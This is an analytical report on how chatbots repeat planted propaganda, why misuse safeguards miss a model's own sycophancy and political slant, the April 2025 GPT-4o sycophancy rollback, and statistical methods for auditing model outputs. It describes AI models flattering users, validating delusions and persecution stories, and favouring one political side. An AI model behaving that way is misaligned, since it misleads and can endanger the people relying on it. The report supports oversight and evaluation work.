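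One claim was that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. The Danish military denied having any such instructor. Before the story appeared, the name was associated online only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so a chatbot that searched for it could find little except the propaganda. Microsoft researchers use the term "data void" for a topic on which the available information is scarce, missing or badly flawed.

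Data voids help explain which falsehoods chatbots repeat. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which the world's press had covered at length, every chatbot correctly called it a Russian atrocity except DeepSeek, which gave the Chinese government's position. Planted pages are a poor explanation for DeepSeek's answer, since the other chatbots had the same web to draw on and answered correctly. Its training or instructions are more likely causes, and replay tests could help distinguish between them. NewsGuard also found worse results in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, and other testers found that chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in languages with little reliable content, such as Gaelic and Finnish.

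How often chatbots repeat planted claims in ordinary use is disputed. NewsGuard's one-third figure doesn't settle it, because it is a failure rate on questions about falsehoods that NewsGuard picked, and most people never ask about subjects such as Jepp Hansen. If one news question in a thousand touched on a planted claim (an invented number), and chatbots repeated the claim a third of the time, about one answer in 3,000 would be affected. Any one user would rarely see such an answer, but a service that handles ten million news questions a day would give over 3,000 of them daily. *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek, 2026) puts weekly use of AI search tools at 24% of the general population in December 2025, so even a low rate could affect many people.

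NewsGuard also has a commercial interest. It sells AI companies a product that corrects false claims and tracks the sites that spread them, and high failure rates in its audits make that product look more necessary. Its audits still deserve consideration, but someone choosing a remedy would also want results from testers without a commercial interest, using questions that real users ask.

The cause is also uncertain. A chatbot may cite Pravda because an attempt to manipulate AI succeeded, or because it found no better source. Sadeghi accepts that some failures are unintended results of propaganda aimed at people. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda's domains but repeated the same stories from other unreliable Russian sources. Those answers therefore didn't depend on Pravda's articles, and blocking its sites wouldn't have prevented them. The network also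 keeps adding new domains to block.

An investigator who suspects planted pages can start with the links in the chatbot's answer and track the websites as they would track accounts, looking for shared hosting, close registration dates and identical text. If the chatbot repeats the claim when the investigator reruns the prompt with web search switched off, the model may have learned it in training, and there may be no link to follow. The investigator then needs an output audit to find other claims learned this way, because no account or prompt will identify them.

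People who plant claims can also cite chatbots that repeat them. NewsGuard has found Russian and Chinese state media quoting chatbots' answers to support claims that had little other backing. Readers see a Western chatbot apparently confirming the story and may have no way of knowing that the chatbot got it from propaganda.

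## Why safeguards against misuse miss a model's own tendencies

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that in early 2025 an OpenAI team was looking for problems on ChatGPT like fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The team wasn't looking for users in distress, so the company didn't see how many people were having disturbing conversations with the chatbot.

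Like investigations that lead to bans, other safeguards against misuse depend mostly on signs that someone is doing something wrong. People who receive flattering or slanted answers rarely show such signs.

### What each safeguard responds to

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to quit their job and open a café, and the chatbot praises a bad plan. Here is what the main safeguards would find in that conversation.

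| Safeguard | How it works | Signal it acts on | In the café conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The company publishes rules on what people may do with the model | A breach of the rules | Asking for business advice is allowed |
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | A request for something harmful | The request is harmless |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs score messages and answers for prohibited content | Recognizable content, such as a threat | Encouragement also appears in good advice |
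| Identity checks | The company verifies or estimates who the user is | The user's identity, age or location | The user is an ordinary adult |
| Rate limits | The company caps the number of requests from an account | Unusual volume | The user sends a few messages |
| Account bans | The company closes accounts that break the rules | Evidence of violations | There are no violations |
| Content labels | A notice or hidden mark identifies material as AI-made | The origin of the material | The user already knows that a chatbot wrote the answer |

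A slanted answer would get past these safeguards in the same way. Someone who asks which political side has been more violent hasn't broken a rule, and a one-sided reply may contain nothing a classifier would flag as prohibited. If the provider directed the slant, the same company also runs the safeguards.

OpenAI had a chance to see the limits of usage policies before ChatGPT existed. Around 2020, people were confiding in Replika, an app for creating AI friends that used OpenAI's language model. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content". That rule limited what other companies could build but didn't change how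 the model answered people in despair.

Heavy use of a chatbot has some connection with harm, so rate limits could be relevant even to flattery. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although their problems may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it. But a rate limit designed to stop automated abuse would rarely affect one person typing for hours. OpenAI has since added break reminders that appear during long sessions, whether or not there is any sign of misuse.

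### The argument and its main exception

The argument has two premises:

1. A safeguard against misuse helps only when it finds the signal it was built for, such as a forbidden request, prohibited content or a suspicious account.
2. When an ordinary user gets a flattering or slanted answer, the conversation usually doesn't contain any of these signals.

It follows that these safeguards usually don't help with flattering or slanted answers.

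Content labels fit the first premise least well, because a company can label every answer. OpenAI's website carried a small warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people trusted the chatbot anyway. It misled one New York accountant by telling him that he was living in a computer simulation.

The second premise has a more important exception: some harmful validation contains content that a classifier can recognize. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test of the updated GPT-4o in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. A classifier trained on eating-disorder content could block such an answer even if nobody knew whether it came from a malicious user or the model's own disposition. A hate-speech classifier could have caught Grok's praise of Hitler, but probably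 not the rightward shift in its answers about government and the economy.

OpenAI now searches conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and it can alert parents if a child indicates plans for self-harm. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, it analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. But these figures measure users' distress, not how ChatGPT affected it. Someone in a manic episode would count whether ChatGPT encouraged their delusion or advised them to see a doctor.

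Harm that builds up gradually is also hard to recognize. A Stanford team that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o found the newer model better at detecting mental health problems, but the lab's director, Nina Vasan, said it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since improved its safeguards for long conversations. Oregon disputes how well even the simpler kind of detection works in a recent lawsuit. KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports the state's allegation that ChatGPT's teen version didn't alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

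Ordinary flattery is even harder to block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 100 business plans deserve encouragement. A balanced chatbot encourages those 50, and a flattering one encourages those 50 and 30 others. A classifier that blocked all encouragement would stop 30 bad answers and 50 good ones. To do better, it would have to judge the plans themselves, and a classifier trained on the same human preferences as the chatbot might make the same mistakes. The rise from 50 to 80 is easy to see, but only by counting across many conversations.

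So the argument holds for most flattery and political slant, but not for validation involving an obviously dangerous subject. A company that relies on classifiers will therefore tend to see the worst individual cases and miss the disposition that produces them.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

In April 2025, a sycophantic version of GPT-4o got through every layer of OpenAI's release testing. OpenAI later explained that it builds each update from many small adjustments, which it tests separately and then combines. This update included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

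The new reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, helped weaken the main reward signal. It had seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer. ChatGPT's memory feature also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first, shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not thought enough about how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

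OpenAI then checked the model in four main ways:

- **Offline evaluations** used prepared test questions on subjects such as math, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception too, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.
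- **A/B tests** gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it. Four employees told the Times that people preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.
- **Hands-on testing** by experts, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", produced the only warning. Some testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

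No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made their work part of the process. This is hard to excuse, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. The A/B test was a poor substitute because, like the new reward signal, it measured whether users liked the answers. It was therefore likely to repeat the training error rather than reveal it.

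The accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but the difference matters for establishing what OpenAI knew before the launch.

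OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions should outweigh good test results and happy users. It released the update, completing the rollout on April 25, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

### Who noticed, and what OpenAI changed

Users began complaining almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it had seen enough to decide on a rollback.

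OpenAI doesn't mention a misuse safeguard detecting the problem in either of its accounts. Asking for an opinion of a business plan breaks no rule, and the update made ChatGPT flatter users without anyone trying to misuse it. The complaints came from people who recognized the flattery. People who believed it had less reason to complain, so OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice subtler flattery.

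OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other evaluations.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

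The first change directly addresses the decision to launch. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction is less convincing, because someone a chatbot has flattered for months may be very satisfied.

Georgetown Law also asks how the company has informed individual users who received dangerous sycophantic answers. After an influence operation, investigators have a list of accounts, but a company that has released a flattering model must search its conversations to identify the affected users. Its misuse team may not have the tools to find the relevant conversations.

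### After the rollback

The rollback didn't fully remove the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. The company described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

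In August, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o after some paying users asked for it. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

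OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it available to developers through the API. It said that newer models had the personality improvements users wanted and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Keegan, in *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control*, cites a different explanation from the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI hadn't been able to mitigate the model's potentially dangerous effects. Both reasons may have contributed.

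This history suggests why companies may find it easier to act against misuse than against a model's own tendencies. A company that bans a propaganda network loses a few customers it didn't want, but making a model less flattering removes something many of its other customers enjoy. That change may also look like a failure by the company's own measures of success.

### When a company blames the user

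Usage policies can also affect how a company describes harm afterwards. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which responded by attributing the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

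OpenAI's lawyers also wrote that the model had directed Raine to support resources more than 100 times, and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

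Both descriptions could fit the same conversations. If Raine disguised his intentions, that could explain why some safeguards failed, but not why the model validated his thoughts, as his parents allege it did. A usage policy sets rules for users, so comparing a conversation with the policy can only show whether the user broke them. To assess the model's part, an investigator would need to replay the conversations with other versions of the model and see whether they responded differently. Raine's conversations about suicide began in March, so the case is better evidence about GPT-4o in general than about the April 25 update.

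Another lawsuit alleges both misuse and a harmful disposition in the same conversations. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, the plaintiff says GPT-4o reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and told him that "powerful forces" were watching him. She also says he used it to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients. OpenAI flagged him as a threat, but a member of its security team restored his account the next day, according to the complaint.

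If these allegations are true, a misuse safeguard found the user, and a person overruled it. A lasting ban might have stopped him from producing more reports with ChatGPT, but it wouldn't have stopped the model from reinforcing other people's delusions. The plaintiff has asked for remedies including both a block on the user's account and safeguards against reinforcing delusional beliefs.

### A balanced model can still write propaganda

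Fixing a model's dispositions wouldn't solve the misuse problem either. A perfectly even-handed model would describe every political dispute fairly and write equally good speeches and articles for either side, so an audit for political bias would find none. But a propagandist could still ask it for a thousand posts supporting one side and none for the other, because the model's even-handedness doesn't control which requests people make.

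The French advertising agency behind the seventy fake newsrooms had Claude give the same story opposite slants. A more balanced model could have done this just as well, so the case comes close to showing that making a model more balanced doesn't prevent this kind of misuse.

Making the model less sycophantic wouldn't prevent this, because the agency wanted articles rather than praise. Making it more honest would help with only some propaganda. A model could refuse to present a false claim as confirmed, but the campaign against data centers drew on a real public debate about electricity prices. Its main deception was that the people posting weren't the Americans they pretended to be, and a model given only a request for a comment may have no information about who will post it. Account investigations and bans are better suited to this problem.

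In its advice to policymakers, CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* also distinguishes whether a model behaves as intended from what it enables people to do. It argues that policymakers are starting to address misuse but are less aware of misalignment. The GPT-4o episode suggests that the same imbalance existed inside OpenAI, where the tests that could block a release focused on malicious users.

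### Complying with users and resisting them

The two aims can also conflict. In the operation tied to Russian state media, the user told Claude to drop its caveats and present every claim as confirmed. Training a model to resist such instructions might make it less sycophantic, but it could also make the model keep a wrong caveat when the user is right to object.

Suppose 100 users object to a chatbot's answers, and 60 of them are right. The chatbot gives in 80% of the time, whoever is right, so it corrects 48 of its mistakes and accepts 32 false objections. If the developer trains it to give in only 30% of the time, it accepts only 12 false objections, but it also corrects only 18 of its 60 mistakes. If some of those mistakes come from a political slant, users will find it harder to argue the chatbot out of that slant.

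The better solution is to train the model to respond to evidence rather than pressure, which could improve both numbers. Some of the conflict will remain, because a propagandist can invent evidence, and a model that can't reliably check it risks either believing a liar or dismissing an honest correction.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it also promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses", and pointed to new controls for the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. These changes could help people whom a model wrongly resists, but they could also make flattery easier to get and its source harder to establish. A user who chooses a warmer tone has asked for warmth, but not for false praise of a business plan. An investigator would have to repeat the question with the setting changed to see how much of the praise came from the user's choice.

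## Auditing a model's outputs in aggregate

An output audit measures a model's answers over many prompts or conversations to find tendencies that no single answer shows. Counting how often the new GPT-4o flattered people would have been such an audit, but none of OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 did this. Unlike an investigator running a replay test, who starts with one suspicious answer and looks for its cause, an auditor has to decide in advance what to count.

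### How to run an audit

1. **Choose a tendency and define it.** "Political bias" is too vague to count. "Gives one side better evidence than the other" is specific enough for two graders to agree most of the time.
2. **Sample prompts that resemble real use.** A company can draw them from its own traffic. Outsiders can use public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, or write their own prompts and keep some private so that developers can't train on them.
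3. **Write mirrored pairs.** To test for slant, make the same request on behalf of opposing sides, such as an essay for rent control and one against it. To test for sycophancy, ask a question with and without the user's opinion.
4. **Collect many answers, including long conversations.** Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers, and some tendencies appear only after several turns.
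5. **Grade the answers.** People should grade a random part of the sample. Another language model can grade the rest if its verdicts match theirs well enough.
6. **Weight the results by usage.** A fault in common conversations affects more people than the same fault in rare ones.
7. **Repeat the audit at every release.** Run the old version again alongside the new one, because a change in the prompts or the grader can also change the score.

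A model may agree with a user because the user is right, so testing for sycophancy requires paired prompts. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to compare each answer with fresh answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and to score whether the substance changed.

For long conversations, a second model can play the user. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play five political characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, in three tones of voice. Each character argued with a chatbot about immigration, vaccines or elections until the chatbot agreed or the case looked hopeless, and the researchers ran 100 replications. They then checked whether GPT-4o could identify the characters from their opening messages. It nearly always got the topic right but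 often confused characters with similar politics, especially the two conservatives. This check matters because a chatbot could seem to treat everyone the same if the simulated users are too similar. The characters were told to win the argument, so they probably pushed harder than most real users do.

Weighting topics by their share of use can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose a chatbot slants 20% of its answers about politics and 1% of its other answers, and politics makes up 2% of its use. Overall, it slants 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.4%, of its answers. An auditor should report both the 20% and the 1.4%, since the overall rate would reassure someone who mostly asks for recipes but mislead someone choosing how to vote.

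### How many conversations it takes

To compare two versions of a model, an auditor needs roughly this many conversations with each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates of the behavior. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Suppose a chatbot endorses users' bad plans in 5% of conversations and an update raises the rate to 7%. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 conversations per version.

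A rare harm takes a different calculation. If it occurs in one conversation in 5,000, the chance of missing it in *n* conversations is (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 15,000 conversations, so an auditor needs that many for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. (A quick way to get this number is to divide 3 by the rate.)

An investigator could carefully read all 50 conversations in one user's account and still learn almost nothing about the rise in bad endorsements or the rare harm. The account would contain 2.5 bad endorsements on average at the old rate and 3.5 at the new rate, but luck alone can easily change the count by more than one. Comparing 50 conversations from before the update with 50 from after it would detect the rise only about 7% of the time, hardly better than the false-alarm rate. There is also a 99% chance that the account contains no example of the rare harm.

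These numbers are optimistic because they assume perfect grading. Suppose the grader catches 80% of the bad endorsements but also flags 3% of the acceptable answers. The measured rates are then about 6.9% and 8.4%, and the smaller gap means the auditor needs about 4,700 conversations per version. For the rare harm, 15,000 conversations contain only three real cases on average, but the same grader would flag about 450 harmless ones, so people would have to check everything it flagged.

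The numbers are also valid only if each conversation is independent. Ten answers to each of 220 prompts usually give an auditor less information than one answer to each of 2,200, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

Published audits are sometimes far smaller than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of whether simulated users can gradually talk the model into helping with election manipulation. The test runs 12 scenarios ten times each, for 120 conversations. On Claude.ai, Opus 5 responded appropriately 91% of the time (margin of error 5 points), and Opus 4.8 did so 93% of the time (margin of error 3 points). The test is too small to show whether the newer model is slightly worse, because detecting a difference of that size would take about 2,900 independent conversations per model.

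### Anthropic's mirrored prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an audit with 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Each pair makes requests on the same contested topic from opposing political sides. An automated grader looks at three things:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
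- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request.

Anthropic tested six models. It wanted to give each one its usual system prompt, but had to run two without any.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
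| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic considered the top four about equally even-handed. GPT-5's lower score is hard to interpret because Anthropic had found that a system prompt can noticeably change the result, and Claude's prompt included an instruction to be even-handed.

Grok's 96% is compatible with the New York Times's finding that xAI's instructions had moved the chatbot's political answers to the right, even apart from any differences between the prompts. Anthropic measured the quality of help that each side gets. A chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favor one of them when someone asks a neutral question, so a high score is weak evidence about how it answers neutral questions.

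Anthropic checked the verdicts of its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against those of other models. The grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders had agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But when most pairs pass, graders often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), so 92% is respectable but not impressive. Models with similar training may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate.

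Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a check on 250 prompts, the gap between graders was largest for Llama 4. As a grader, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one just observed that the issue was complex, or when one was clearly more persuasive, while Claude failed such pairs. Llama's 66% therefore depends partly on how strict the grader was.

Anthropic still uses the 1,350 pairs, and since at least Opus 5 it has reported results both with and without the system prompt, which helps identify the source of a tendency. Opus 5 was more even-handed than Opus 4.8, and the improvement was largest without the system prompt, which suggests that it came from training. The improvement was concentrated in tasks such as persuasive essays, where Opus 4.8 had more often attached disclaimers to only one side. On Claude.ai, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing perspectives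 in 75.8% of answers, compared with 59.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures are not comparable with the 35% that Sonnet 4.5 scored in 2025, because Anthropic has since changed the evaluation and notes that older models' scores vary between reports as a result.

This audit's main limitation is that each test is one short prompt and one answer, mostly about American politics. Anthropic also weighted every topic equally, regardless of how much people discuss it.

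### OpenAI's five kinds of political bias

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question about the border, for example, is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user claims that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't being used.

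GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing a political question without good reason.

Separate scores help distinguish sycophancy, which shows up as amplifying the user's stance, from slant, which shows up as covering the same side more fully every time.

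OpenAI found little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones did. The highest average bias scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, also scored above zero.

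OpenAI also ran its grader on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. This estimate weights topics by usage, which makes the problem look tiny because the total includes answers about recipes and spreadsheets. OpenAI attributed the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. If, hypothetically, 1% of responses concerned politics, the estimate would show only that fewer than 1% of those were biased. OpenAI didn't say how large its sample was. Supporting a limit of 0.01% with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 responses with no biased ones among them.

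An outside test of newer models gave much less reassuring results. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) made identical requests about subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as Obama and Reagan, and measured whether the models framed both subjects consistently and answered helpfully. A model can score well on consistency by hedging everything, or on helpfulness by enthusiastically adopting every prompt's stance, so only a model that scores well on both has avoided these shortcuts.

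GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistent framing and 76.3% for helpfulness. Among the commercial models, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest framing score (47.4%) and the later Grok 4.3 had the lowest (25.2%). In one example, a model criticized Christianity at length but declined a matching request about Islam, offering a critique of specific doctrines and movements instead. Phan and colleagues point out that each choice may be defensible on its own, so the bias can be detected only in aggregate.

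These scores are averages on a three-point scale, so 38.0% doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 slanted the other 62% of pairs. The test also depends on how well the subjects match. Obama and Reagan had different records, so a fair writer wouldn't criticize them in identical terms. Anthropic's test avoids this problem because each pair stays on one topic, but it can't show whether a model protects one politician more than another.

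### Journalists grade the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on the audit *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages, and professional journalists reviewed the answers.

The EBU (2025) reports that 45% of answers from four AI assistants had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers and serious accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, so if each assistant supplied the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Most of the difference came from sourcing. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each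 of the others.

In an earlier BBC study, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, and this fell to 37% in this audit. For the other 21 broadcasters, there are no earlier figures to compare.

Even with human graders, broadcasters have an interest in these results, because chatbots compete with them for audiences and can damage their reputations by misquoting them. Still, the results are better evidence about ordinary use than NewsGuard's tests, since the questions covered the news in general rather than known falsehoods.

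The 45% figure includes errors such as an outdated fact about a prime minister, whether they help the left, the right or nobody, so it doesn't measure slant. To find a disposition that pushes beliefs in one direction, an auditor would have to sort the errors by whom they favor and see whether they cancel out.

### Counting patterns in real conversations

Test prompts can miss whatever their writers didn't think of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million real Claude.ai conversations, which came from one week in December 2025, according to The Decoder. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used Clio, a tool that uses an AI model to rate conversations and summarize groups of similar ones, so researchers can study patterns without reading users' messages.

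They were looking for conversations that might "disempower" the user in one of three ways:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments over to the model, for example by letting it decide whether a partner is "toxic".
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending romantic messages that the model wrote.

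BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports severe reality distortion in one in 1,300 conversations and severe action distortion in one in 6,000. In a sample of 1.5 million, those rates correspond to about 1,150 and 250 conversations. An audit of 2,200 conversations would probably have found one or two cases of severe reality distortion and none of severe action distortion. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

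In some of the worst conversations, Claude validated stories of persecution or grandiose spiritual identities with words such as "CONFIRMED". Some users later said they had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, or that they regretted sending messages it had drafted. For most conversations, the study measures the potential for harm, because the researchers had only single transcripts and couldn't see what people believed or did afterward.

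Rates this low are sensitive to grading errors. If the AI raters had wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,150 cases of reality distortion would be false alarms. The qualitative examples show that such conversations exist, but not how common they are.

The study also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, so satisfaction was a poor guide here, as it was in OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o. These conversations also became more common among those rated between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma, McCain and colleagues don't attribute the increase to those models, because the kind of people who gave ratings, or how much they trusted AI, may also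 have changed.

A count like this can't separate the user's contribution from the model's. Some users repeatedly asked "what should I say", and many assistants would have answered. Others may have received an endorsement they didn't ask for. To tell these cases apart, researchers could write fictional versions of the flagged conversations in neutral wording and see how the model responds. This would also avoid reusing private messages.

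### Comparing audits with account investigations

| | Account-level threat intelligence | Output audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An account or a network of accounts | A tendency across many answers |
| Signal | Deceptive prompts, shared infrastructure, repeated habits | Different rates between mirrored prompts, versions or models |
| Data needed | Full records for a few suspects | Thousands of answers, without users' identities |
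| Who can do it | Mainly the company, with leads from outsiders | Anyone for test prompts, but usually only the company for private conversations |
| Privacy cost | High for the people under investigation | None with invented users, some with real conversations |
| Blind spots | Tendencies that affect ordinary users, and misuse on other services | Small campaigns, and tendencies nobody thought to measure |

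An audit would probably have missed the French agency's seventy fake newsrooms, because their articles would have been a tiny part of Claude's output and their opposite slants would have canceled out in an average. Investigating the agency's account would not have shown how Claude answers other people's questions about Congo.

If a propaganda network generates enough conversations, the model will seem to have a slant of its own in a sample of real traffic. An auditor can test for this by limiting how many conversations any one account contributes, or by checking whether the slanted answers come from a few accounts. If they do, the misuse team should take over. If the slant is spread across unconnected users, the people who train the model and write its instructions should look at it first.

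### Objections to output audits

OpenAI argues that multiple-choice tests, such as the Political Compass quiz, cover only a narrow slice of everyday use and miss bias that appears in realistic conversations. A model that must pick "agree" or "disagree" on a quiz may never say either to a user who asks an open question. This is a good reason not to treat a quiz result as a measure of influence. But quizzes are easy to repeat, so auditors can still use them to detect changes in a model, as Brookings did with Grok.

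People also don't agree on what counts as neutral. Anthropic concedes this, and *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) calls the need for a clear definition urgent. Mirrored pairs partly avoid the problem, because an auditor can find unequal treatment without deciding where the political center is. But equal treatment is wrong when the evidence is one-sided. For example, a model shouldn't make equally confident cases for and against the safety of a well-tested vaccine. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, so an auditor has to check factual questions against evidence and use mirrored pairs only for disputes about values.

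Auditors can also ask the public how slanted a model's answers seem. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some popular models as leaning left, and that a small change to the prompt could produce answers that more users trusted. Human ratings also address a gap in research on sycophancy, since Batzner and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive it. But readers may see a correct answer as slanted, or distrust it, because they dislike it, and a developer who trained on their ratings could bring back the sycophancy that audits are supposed to catch.

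The charge that developers grade themselves is harder to answer. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that most of that model's system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Companies also have a commercial stake in the scores. Fortune (2025) reported that they faced new federal procurement rules and that complaints about bias could become serious business risks. Two competitors' models scored higher than Claude, and Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions for others to run, both of which count in its favor. Phan and colleagues used one model as the judge in training and a different one for the final evaluation, which makes it harder for a model to score well merely by learning what the training judge rewards. Even so, a company chooses which tendencies to measure and which results to publish, so outside audits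 are needed as well.

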